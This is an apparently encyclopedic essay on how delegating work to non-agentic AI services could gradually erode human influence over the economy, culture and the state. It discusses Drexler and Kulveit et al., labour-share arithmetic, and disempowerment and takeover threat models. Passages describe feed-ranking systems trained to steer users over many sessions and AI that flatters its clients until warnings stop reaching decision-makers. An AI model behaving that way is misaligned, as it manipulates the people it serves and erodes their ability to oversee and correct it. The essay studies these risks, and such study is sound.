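# Gradual disempowerment through delegation to non-agentic AI services

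## AI services, AI agents and human control

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence over society's main institutions that builds up through many small steps, without anyone seizing power. Most writing about losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) has pictured something more abrupt, in which one very capable system with its own aims outwits the people who built it. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such a system. A bank hands its credit checks to software, a ministry hands over benefit assessments, and a news site hands over the choice of what goes at the top of the page. In each case, people delegate to a system a function that a person used to perform. Each delegation may be sensible on its own, but the worry is that together they reduce human influence over these institutions.

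Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described a world in which many task-focused AI systems together do whatever a single all-purpose machine could do, and argued that this was a safer route to advanced AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system followed its instructions. If both are right, relying on well-behaved AI services would be safer than relying on a single all-purpose machine, but people could still gradually lose control.

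The idea took about six years to reach its present form. Drexler's report mentioned threats to employment and privacy, but it mainly aimed to show that nobody needs to build a dangerous autonomous agent. In the same year Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the essay "What failure looks like". Half of it describes a gradual decline in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, while their ability to get what they actually want lags behind. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay on "multipolar failure" shifted attention from individual systems to the process around them. In its main story, companies automate one department after another and trade more and more with each other, until production no longer serves people, and it hardly matters which particular systems do the work. Kulveit and colleagues extended this to culture and government, and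 argued that institutions have served people tolerably well so far because they could not run without people.

### Services and agents

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and pursues no goal beyond that task. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions.

Drexler uses "services" more broadly, to mean "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. He describes agents as "a class of service-providing products". A self-driving car fits both categories because it makes its own choices for an hour at a time while doing only what the passenger ordered. Drexler wanted to do without one kind of agent, the "AGI agent" (artificial general intelligence), which would improve itself and pursue open-ended goals in the world. He thought it would be harder to build than a collection of services and would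 offer little that the collection could not.

The usual candidate for a sharp test of agency is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, but Drexler objects that its conditions are far too easy to meet. By the theorem, anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. That is, there is some function u that gives each outcome o a number, such that the chosen action a makes the sum of p(o given a) × u(o) as large as possible. AI researchers have often taken this as their model of an agent. Yet a system that never does anything meets the conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally. Any system that acts only once also meets them, because a single choice cannot contradict another. Even a translation program, which people don't regard as dangerous, meets them.

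Intelligence does not separate AI agents from AI services either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a highly intelligent machine might have terrible goals. Drexler uses it to argue that such a machine might equally have a very small goal, such as completing a paragraph in good French.

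That leaves the scope and duration of the goal. The useful distinction is whether a system's current behavior depends on what happens after the task is over. This is a matter of degree, and Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and none between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Four hard cases

Drexler's own example is translation. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and the task ends. A first-rate translator may need to know a lot of psychology, philosophy and geophysics, but he argues that if developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use all of that knowledge for translating. Describing such a system as having plans for the future adds little. Of the four cases, this is the only one that clearly fits the description of a non-agentic service, though even here a reader who does not know the original language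 cannot easily check the result.

A feed-ranking algorithm, the software that orders the posts in a social network, looks like a service at first. The user opens the app, and the algorithm turns a few thousand candidate posts into an ordered list. But its client is the company, not the user, and the company typically trains it on a proxy, a measurable quantity such as clicks or viewing time that stands in for what people actually want. Its output also affects its later input, because what people read changes what they will click on next. The system is still a service if engineers train it to predict the next click. But if they train it to maximise the hours a user spends in the app over the coming year, training favours whatever steers that user over many sessions, and the system starts to fit the definition of an agent. The user could not tell from the screen which kind of system is running.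 Drexler lists "comfortable filter bubbles" among the risks of his own model and remarks on how much scope there will be for AI systems "to please the people they harm".

Trading algorithms can have bounded or open-ended tasks. A program with an order to sell 50,000 shares by the close of the market at the best available price takes hundreds of steps and chooses the timing and size of each sale, so it technically meets the definition of an agent. But the order completely bounds what it does, and it stops at the close. A similar program could instead receive a pot of money and an instruction to make it grow, with no end date. Drexler singles out such adaptive "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem. The code of the two programs might differ little. They differ mostly in their mandates, which one person writes and another can quietly widen.

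The last case is an insurer that links three programs. One sorts incoming claims by complexity and suspicion of fraud, another decides whether the policy covers the damage and for how much, and a third sends the money. Drexler expects this architecture everywhere, with high-level services employing and coordinating lower-level ones. He rejects the idea that such a set amounts to one big agent. The insurer can query any component separately or have a competing program check its work, which is impossible with a single sealed system. That seems right as far as it goes, though he left for further study whether combined services can drift into agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. Yet no employee of the insurer now makes any judgement on an ordinary claim, even though the chain has no goal beyond processing claims and contains nothing that anyone would call a schemer. This is the most important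 of the four cases for gradual disempowerment, because knowing that the programs are services does so little to show whether people remain in control.

### Advising, deciding and acting

Delegation also varies in depth, as in the handling of an insurance claim for a water-damaged kitchen. At the shallowest level, the program advises by proposing a payment of $4,000, which a claims adjuster approves or changes. At a deeper level, the program decides the payment, which stands unless the customer appeals, and a clerk transfers the money. At the deepest level, the program also makes the transfer.

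Software can advise, decide or act, but it does not always take on these roles in that order. Payment software has moved money on clerks' instructions for decades without deciding anything. Software that advises can also become the decider without anyone's job title changing. An insurance adjuster who handles two hundred files a day and changes one in a hundred of a program's proposals still has the formal power to decide, but someone who wanted to change what the insurer pays would do better to talk to whoever configures the program. Software remains an adviser only if the person who receives its advice has the time, the competence and a reason to disagree.

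The effect of an AI adviser also depends on what developers train it to do. Drexler distinguishes two objectives that are easily confused. Developers can score advice by the overall outcome, which includes whether the client accepted it, and then a system can raise its score by becoming more persuasive. Or they can score it by what would happen if the client followed it, which removes the reward for persuasion. He thinks the second is possible but allows that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. The main disagreement between the two texts is that Drexler expects people to take advice on the largest decisions but still make the choice themselves, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind.

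### What it means to have influence

Human influence is the degree to which outcomes would change if people wanted something different. O(P) is the outcome when people want P, and O(P′) is the outcome if they want P′ instead and everything else starts out the same. Their influence is how far the outcome moves from O(P) in the direction of P′. If O(P′) equals O(P), people have no influence.

An office thermostat shows why the definition of disempowerment concerns influence rather than satisfaction. Suppose the dial is connected to nothing, the building stays at 21 degrees all year, and everybody in it likes 21 degrees. They have the temperature they want but no influence over it, so they couldn't change it if they came to prefer 18. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which an institution satisfies what people want, so the office is fully aligned on temperature. They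 use "disempowerment" to mean the inability to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Satisfaction and influence usually go together, so it is easy to mistake satisfaction for control.

The test makes more sense when applied to groups, since a single voter almost never changes an election. The choice of group also matters. The insurer's directors can raise or lower every payment in the country by changing one threshold, while claimants and adjusters may have lost most of the say they had. Influence has then moved to fewer people, but it is still human influence. Kulveit and colleagues treat this concentration of power as a separate danger from their main concern, in which power effectively passes to AI systems and no group of people holds it. In practice the two could be hard to tell apart for some time.

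A more serious difficulty is that institutions shape what people want, a point Kulveit and colleagues make about culture. If a feed-ranking system shifts people's tastes towards what it already supplies, outcomes will closely match their wants, and anyone who looked only at the match could wrongly conclude that the public was in control. The imagined change in wants therefore has to come from outside the system. Nobody can run that experiment on a whole society, so the nearest substitute is to find occasions when public opinion moved for an independent reason and check whether the institution followed.

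People influence institutions through explicit and implicit control. Explicit control consists of deliberate actions such as voting, regulating, striking, and buying from one company while boycotting another. Implicit control is the influence people have because institutions need their work and cooperation. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever its ideology. A police force made up of people can refuse an order, and ministers know it. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may be the more important of the two, and the harder to appreciate, since nobody has ever seen a society without it. Explicit control can also depend on implicit control. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. If software can do their jobs, they may keep the legal right to strike but lose their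 leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less control. The economy grows, perhaps very fast, and people live on investments or state payments, while a rising share of decisions and resources doesn't involve them. For culture, the paper draws a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before, but live in states where their cultures have little influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. The paper suggests this could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if supply chains for human necessities decay because people have too little money to be worth serving.

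Relative disempowerment is much easier to believe in, but also easier to dismiss, since someone who cares only about living standards might reasonably see no problem with it. However, people who lack control cannot correct things if living standards later fall. Kulveit and colleagues add that even if living standards never fell, humanity would lose the ability to direct its resources to ends of its own choosing, which they consider an enormous loss in itself.

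### How far the present economy fits

Drexler openly presented his model as both a description and a recommendation. He said that AI already reached people as services, such as translation, search and speech recognition, and would continue to do so. He also said that developers ought to keep to this pattern because it was safer. He considered it fortunate that the two claims agreed, since it is easier to persuade people to adopt a safety measure that fits where the industry is already heading.

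In 2023, with large language models in wide use, Drexler revisited the report and judged that its picture had held up well. He had expected separate specialised systems, but a single general model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Still, people were adapting these models to particular roles, so the world continued to look to him like one of AI services. He conceded that general agents seemed more directly within reach than he had supposed. He still saw little need for them, but thought that people would probably build them.

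On 8 September 2026 Meta released Muse, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", close to the opposite of performing a bounded task on request. Muse browses the web, sends emails, books travel and shops. Six weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up and that a quarter of them used it daily, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. The number of people who set Muse up doesn't show how many rely on it. According to internal figures from some weeks after the launch, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and a little over 4 million used it in some way. The counts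 may come from different weeks, but both seem consistent with a few million regular users.

OpenAI followed at the end of September with Dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). On 2 December the company extended Dots from its $100-a-month subscription to its $20 one and opened them to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

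The new products are still partly consistent with the services picture. OpenAI measures progress on bounded tasks such as booking a class, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Forlini reports that it has also begun to route different tasks to different underlying models to save computing power. A Dot is therefore itself partly an arrangement of services, and an agent that mainly runs errands fits Drexler's broad category. It now seems less plausible that the market would keep to the narrow category without encouragement. By late 2026, the idea of a services economy partly describes how people use AI, but it is also a proposal for how they should use it.

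It is also hard to say who Muse's client is. Most users pay nothing, and Meta plans to charge the seller a fee whenever Muse helps to complete a sale. Osmonbekov points out that this arrangement gives Meta more influence over which sellers people come across at all. Choosing what to buy is one of the main forms of explicit control. Shoppers who ask for running shoes will presumably still get them, and would get hiking boots if they changed their minds, but they will have less influence over whose shoes they get. Meta is also working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents, with no website for a person to look at.

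AI use among businesses is widespread but, so far, shallow. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the results up to the release of 22 October 2026, in which 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees had used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Other measures are higher. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. That figure seems to rest on payment records from the corporate-card company Ramp, whose customers are probably not typical, so it is not directly comparable with the Census rate. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives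 in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in early 2026 and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI.

The same executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Similarly, in the Census survey supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their headcount in the previous six months, and the rest divided almost evenly between increases and cuts (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Both surveys predate the consumer agents and several generations of models, so they describe early 2026 better than late 2026.

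All these figures measure use or payment. They don't show whether a firm's AI drafts emails or sets prices, which is the distinction that matters for human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A company could give every employee a chatbot and still score close to zero on both measures.

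## The argument that influence can be lost without any agent

Where Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether human disempowerment would follow, Kulveit and colleagues begin with institutions. Shortened, their six claims are:

1. Economies, governments and cultures roughly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
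2. They do so because people steer them deliberately (explicit control) and because they can't run without people's work and thought (implicit control).
3. If they come to rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state depend on one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
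6. If the failures grow, people end up disempowered, possibly to the point where they can't secure basic needs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* states that people can lose influence without a scheming machine. Institutions can drift away from what people want "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". The paper's conclusion adds that the cause need not be "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", since people and institutions following their own local incentives are enough. But the body of the paper doesn't always keep to this position, so it is worth checking which claims depend on AI agents and which require only cheap, competent services.

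### From dependence to weaker control

Premise 1, that institutions roughly serve people, describes the world before AI, so it assumes nothing about AI agents or services. In its favour, household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so most of what firms produce ends up as something a person chose to buy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with nearly all of the paper but thinks institutions are often terrible at satisfying people. He thinks people get by because modern economies produce so much surplus that even terrible institutions serve them well enough. If so, the surplus could also hide a decline in institutions' performance for quite a while.

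Premise 2, about explicit and implicit control, doesn't need AI either. Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, conceded in an online discussion that institutions' need for people gives those people some bargaining power but doesn't strictly limit how far institutions can disempower them. Mowshowitz would add people's ability to rebel, which the six claims leave out, although the paper discusses it in connection with policing. Culture was similarly constrained because ideas could spread only through people, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit was loose, and many harmful creeds have lasted for centuries.

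AI first enters the argument in premise 3, that relying less on people weakens both kinds of control. Relying less on people requires a substitute for their work, but the substitute doesn't need goals. In the earlier insurer example, the claims adjusters lose their leverage once three linked programs can process the claims. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with the pocket calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate and what the answer meant. AI can increasingly make both decisions. A collection of services could too, provided some of them choose and assign the tasks for the others.

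*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against autonomous agents. If a firm of 50 people with good software takes the customers of a firm of 500, most of the 500 lose their bargaining power even though no AI agent was involved.

One of the paper's mechanisms, "anticipatory disinvestment", barely requires working AI. If students expect software to take over translation, fewer of them train as translators and employers stop paying for the training. Ten years later, the software faces weaker human competition than it would have otherwise, even if it was mediocre when the students made their choice. How far this must go before people lose their leverage is a separate question, which depends on the labour share of national income and on the experience of "rentier" states, which are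 funded by oil instead of taxes.

Mowshowitz thinks the argument has an unstated seventh assumption: people will increasingly set up AI systems to act autonomously, because those who insist on direct control will lose to those who don't. He seems to mean agents, since he expects many systems to become fully autonomous, often with open-ended goals such as making the most money. But Premise 3 requires only that systems act without approval, which they can do without open-ended goals. The insurer's payment program, for example, sends money all day without anyone's approval and has no goal beyond the next payment.

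Premise 4, about bad incentives, needs optimisation, which is also possible without agency. The paper mentions A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a page to random groups of users and keeps the one that performs better. Each test is just a statistical comparison, but a company that runs a thousand a week will find more ways to hold people's attention than one that relies on its editors' hunches. Obedient systems can also make a bad institution worse by replacing staff who sometimes show restraint. An adjuster who thinks a refusal is cruel may look for a reason to pay, whereas software will refuse the claim unless someone has written that leniency into its instructions.

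By the same reasoning, delegating to software helps when incentives are good. An insurer that rewards quick and accurate payments will get more of them from software too. The claim is therefore qualified with "to the extent that", and it predicts a net loss only where the gap between what institutions reward and what people want is already large.

### How failures spread, and where the burden goes

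In an appendix, Kulveit and colleagues describe how the economy, culture and the state influence one another. Companies shape culture through advertising and by owning media, and most of the largest social networks belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Companies also influence governments through lobbying and campaign donations. Governments decide which contracts the courts enforce and what schools teach. Culture affects how people vote, what they buy and which careers they respect, so a new stigma can leave an industry short of talent. All these channels existed before AI, so premise 5 doesn't depend on AI agents.

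According to the paper, the ways the economy, culture and the state influence one another are indifferent to human values, and they can do harm as easily as they can provide the checks people usually expect. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both legislation and attitudes to smoking. Tobacco is also an example of correction, since governments eventually restricted smoking and public attitudes turned against it.

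Suppose automation alone would reduce people's influence in each domain by an amount p, and each domain passes on a fraction a of its total loss to each of the other two. The total loss d in each domain is then d = p + 2ad, which gives d = p/(1 − 2a). If a is 0.25, the connections between domains double the loss, and as a approaches 0.5, the loss grows until no influence is left. If losses in one domain instead increase people's influence in the others, a is negative, and at −0.25 the connections reduce the loss by a third. Nobody has measured a, and it surely differs from one connection to another.

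*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the connections will do harm because similar incentives act on all three domains. AI companies profit from weaker regulation, for instance, while states compete with each other to develop AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper considers only feedback that reinforces the risk and leaves out resistance, which amounts to ruling out negative values of a.

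Writers also disagree about where disempowerment would start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, because that is where people form the values with which they govern the economy and the state. Tom Davidson starts with wealth instead in his rough notes, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thinks that as long as people are much richer than AI systems, they will dominate the demand for culture, even if AI produces most of it. He also expects people who visibly flourish to gain status and others to copy them. This offers some protection, but less if the software that selects and produces culture also shapes what people want.

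Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one domain to correct another can shift the burden onto the domain that does the correcting. Suppose automation eliminates most wages, and the state responds by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. People can afford what they need again, but the state gains leverage over them because they depend on its payments, and they lose leverage over the state because it no longer depends on their taxes. If the state protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it similarly gains power over what they hear, including about the state itself. Giving voters more direct power would tie the state more closely to public opinion, and therefore to whatever shapes public opinion.

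*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the problem and proposes a tax on AI, which it concludes legislatures must pass early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes the tax easier to pass, but a later government could still repeal it or keep the money. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its scenario for around 2049, attempts to regulate one system with another fail because the regulating system becomes short-sighted in the same way.

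That is a much stronger claim than burden shifting, and a scenario can't establish it. The shift may be an improvement, since a state with fair elections and independent courts might do better than a labour market at looking after people who can't work. Davidson also suggests that the state could reduce the dependence by using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the yearly return. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year, though they would still need the state to enforce their property rights, as shareholders do today.

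### Where the paper assumes agents

Several passages do assume AI agents, mostly where Kulveit and colleagues describe how far the process could go. Most of these have a counterpart in a world of services:

| Passage that assumes agents | Counterpart with services only |
|---|---|
| Some AI systems effectively own themselves | Companies and trusts own the assets, and software manages them under mandates that nobody revisits |
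| AI systems command a growing share of resources | Firms spend a growing share of their revenue on computing and electricity |
| AI systems outbid people for land and energy | Data centre operators outbid households in order to serve corporate customers |
| AI systems consume culture, and human creators cater to them | Search, ranking and summarising software decides what reaches readers, so writers write for the software |
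| Culture operates mainly for and between AI systems | No real counterpart: programs can exchange text, but they have no use for it |

The first four substitutions leave most of the argument intact. A household that can't afford electricity is no better off if the winning bidder is a company with a service contract. However, the services version always has a client. The trust has beneficiaries, and the data centre and the corporate customers have shareholders. This is a serious difficulty for premise 6, that people as a whole end up disempowered.

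Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own it. Economic power could become extremely concentrated, but humans would still hold it. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were well aligned, since those systems could warn them. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though technical alignment is solved, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

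In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic asked for a simple, plausible story in which power doesn't end up with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The critic asked, for example, how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. This objection is harder to answer for services than for agents, because an agent that owns property could in principle come to own more than people do, while a service owns nothing.

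A co-author replied in the same discussion that companies and governments will align AI systems more with the institutions themselves than with the individuals nominally in charge. He thinks even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them. This is plausible and doesn't require AI agents. British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who decides neither the rates nor the spending. But English kings lost that power to Parliament through civil war and revolution, so some people still held it.

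The critic also pointed out that companies mostly act in their shareholders' interests, even though few shareholders know what their companies are doing. But as with the office thermostat, the fact that people get what they want doesn't prove that they have influence. Shareholders who never attend a meeting do still have real influence, because they can spend their dividends on whatever they like.

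Davidson himself sketches how even the owners could lose out. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that delivers unwelcome truths. Governments want AI that justifies their policies, and the companies' own staff come to believe that their products are honest. Eventually nobody with power receives a warning they would take seriously. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still doesn't rate it highly, partly because AI must be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. The scenario works with services as well as agents, because each system gives its client the answers that the client rewards.

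Without agents, the six claims support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Most people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state, while a small group of owners and officials keeps much of theirs. For everyone to lose influence, the owners must also lose control of their own institutions, and the argument for that is much weaker. If AI takes the form of services, concentration of power looks more likely than a universal loss of influence.

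*Gradual Disempowerment* also says that the loss could be effectively irreversible, but none of its six claims is directly about reversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats irreversibility as a separate step that must be shown. It counts gradual disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Delegation alone doesn't show this, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Since a service wouldn't resist being replaced, as an agent might, the obstacle has to lie elsewhere, perhaps in skills that people have lost or in the people who profit from the arrangement.

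### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

This argument is easy to confuse with an earlier account of slow catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, many smaller disruptions caused by AI interact and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

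Her main illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have polluted public debate, criminals break into networked household devices, and states watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI application in the story could have caused all this.

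*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both accounts under the heading "gradual loss of control". It defines the category in Kasirzadeh's terms, then illustrates it with the displacement of workers from the gradual disempowerment scenario. Both processes are slow, and neither depends on a single superintelligence. But in Kasirzadeh's account, damage accumulates until it ends in an obvious disaster, whereas gradual disempowerment can accumulate through delegations that work well. Infrastructure keeps running, and the economy may grow quickly. Someone watching for blackouts and market crashes might therefore foresee Kasirzadeh's catastrophe but miss gradual disempowerment completely.

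The remedies differ for the same reason. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data about growing risks, much as financial regulators track threats to the whole banking system. Such bodies could find every sector working reliably and miss that people's influence over all of them is shrinking. Her story also involves agents, including networks of hijacked devices with "agentic abilities" and, presumably, an attacker behind the coordinated attack on three continents.

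She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. Gradual disempowerment might partly explain the permanence. If software had run food distribution for thirty years and nobody remembered how to do it by hand, a long blackout would be much harder to recover from.

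### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

Another objection is that even if people lose their influence, this need not be bad. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper compared humanity with the European aristocracy. Industrialisation ended the aristocrats' dominance, but many stayed rich or became richer, and nearly everybody else gained. Similarly, people might live well in an economy where AI systems hold most of the power, trading peacefully with them under laws that protect both. The AI systems might also matter morally. If people are content to let their children grow up, become powerful and pursue their own aims, it seems arbitrary to deny this to an equally sophisticated mind because it runs on silicon.

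Others in the discussion asked what people could offer such systems in trade. The answer was that people would own land, businesses and investments, as pensioners do now. But if AI systems managed capital better than people, they might eventually own nearly all of it, and it isn't obvious that human laws would bind minds far more capable than the lawmakers. Both sides assume that the AI systems are agents with property and plans.

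Most of the moral argument based on the aristocracy's loss of power fails if the successors are AI services. The argument relies on AI systems having rich preferences about the world, but a service has no goals beyond its task. Power passed from the aristocracy to manufacturers, merchants and eventually workers, whose lives went better as a result. If power passes to claims software and ranking algorithms, there may be nobody whose gain could make up for what people lose. Kulveit and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children", which describes a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it.

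This doesn't prove that services have no interests, because the definition of a service concerns what a system pursues, not whether it has experiences. Carlsmith, in *The stakes of AI moral status*, observes that most people treat AI systems like tools, which would be wrong if the systems were "moral patients", beings that matter in themselves. In an interview presented by Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. One of his arguments is that fulfilling a being's desires might matter even if the being isn't conscious, though much then depends on what counts as a desire.

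If moral status depends on desires, services are about the weakest candidates for it, since a translation program has at most a "desire" to finish the translation. If it depends on experience, a service that could suffer might have a claim to decent treatment, but it would not follow that the service should control pension policy, about which it has no preferences.

The part of the objection about human welfare still holds, because it doesn't depend on the interests of AI systems. People with less influence may still live well. Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. This argument supports delegation for people's own sake, and it applies to services as much as to agents.

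It does assume that the arrangement will keep serving people after institutions stop needing them. An aristocrat who lost his political power could still rely on property laws, because the manufacturers and merchants who gained power wanted those laws for themselves. Services have no such stake in the law. Their owners do, but they need laws that protect owners, which would do little for people who own nothing.

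## How much work services must take over before people lose leverage

People who own no land or shares can still bargain with their work. Premise 3, that people lose control as institutions rely less on them, therefore depends on how much of that work AI services take over and what the remaining work is then worth.

The main objection to the premise is that services are too narrow to make people unnecessary. Somebody has to notice that a task needs doing, pass results from one service to the next, handle cases that fit no category and take responsibility for mistakes. If services do 90% of the tasks, the work still can't be finished until people do the rest, so those people can demand high pay. The state also still needs them because it taxes their wages. On this view, workers and taxpayers keep most of their bargaining power as long as some tasks require people, and only a fully general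 AI agent could take over all of those tasks.

Small gaps in automation can give people a lot of power. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers, fewer than one American worker in 3,000, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years. That power belonged to the dockworkers, and it lasted because the ports couldn't quickly replace them. American air traffic controllers were just as essential when they went on strike in 1981, but the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept a reduced schedule going with supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work. People filling a gap have less leverage when many others could take their place, which matters a great deal if automation is pushing millions of people towards the same few gaps.

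### A model of automation by tasks

Economists often study automation with a task-based model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in "Automation and New Tasks" (2019). It treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose that task, but production becomes cheaper, which raises demand for the work people still do. New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh used a similar model in "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024) to study what happens to wages if automation continues until few or no tasks are left for people.

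A simple model uses three numbers. The first, b, is the share of tasks that services have taken over. The second, c, is the cost of an automated task relative to the cost of having a person do it, so c = 0.01 means that the service is a hundred times cheaper. The third, s, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from expensive tasks to cheap ones. When s is above 1, buyers spend more in total on tasks that become cheaper. When s is exactly 1, the share of spending that goes to each task doesn't depend on its price. When s is below 1, the tasks complement each other, like a car's engine and its wheels. If engines become cheaper, wheels make up a larger share of spending.

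In this model, spending on a task is proportional to its price raised to the power 1−s. Human tasks have a price of 1, so total spending on them is proportional to 1−b. Spending on automated tasks is proportional to b·c^(1−s). If the owners of the services receive all the money for automated tasks, labour's share of income is:

labour share = (1−b) / (b·c^(1−s) + 1−b)

Suppose services cost a hundredth of what people cost (c = 0.01) and have taken over 90% of tasks. If s is 1, c^(1−s) is also 1, and people earn 10% of income. If s is 0.5, c^(1−s) is 0.1, and people earn 0.1/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 53%. The table gives labour's share for other values, with c fixed at 0.01.

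| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 53% | 10% | 1% |
| 95% | 34% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

When tasks complement each other (s = 0.5), automating the first half of them lowers labour's share of total income by less than 10 percentage points. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% lowers it by another 44 points. Leverage that comes from being needed could therefore last a long time and then fall fast, with little warning from labour's share during the first half of automation.

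The model also supports the objection because, perhaps surprisingly, people do better as the services get cheaper when tasks complement each other. If an automated task costs a ten-thousandth of a human one, labour's share is 92% at 90% automation and still 50% at 99%. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's time, so live music becomes more expensive relative to factory goods, which keep getting cheaper. In an economy of AI services, the work people still had to do would become relatively expensive in the same way.

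The answer then depends on s, and nobody knows its value for an economy of AI services. Broad categories such as food, manufactured goods and services seem to complement each other, since people don't stop going to the doctor when televisions get cheaper. But customers can easily switch from a travel agency with staff to one that runs on software. If most human work has a close automated substitute like this, the right-hand column is more relevant, and people lose most of their income well before AI services can do everything.

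### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds c fixed, but c depends on wages, which automation changes. When services go from doing 90% of tasks to 99%, the people they replace compete for the remaining 1%. Wages fall, which brings the cost of a person closer to the cost of a service.

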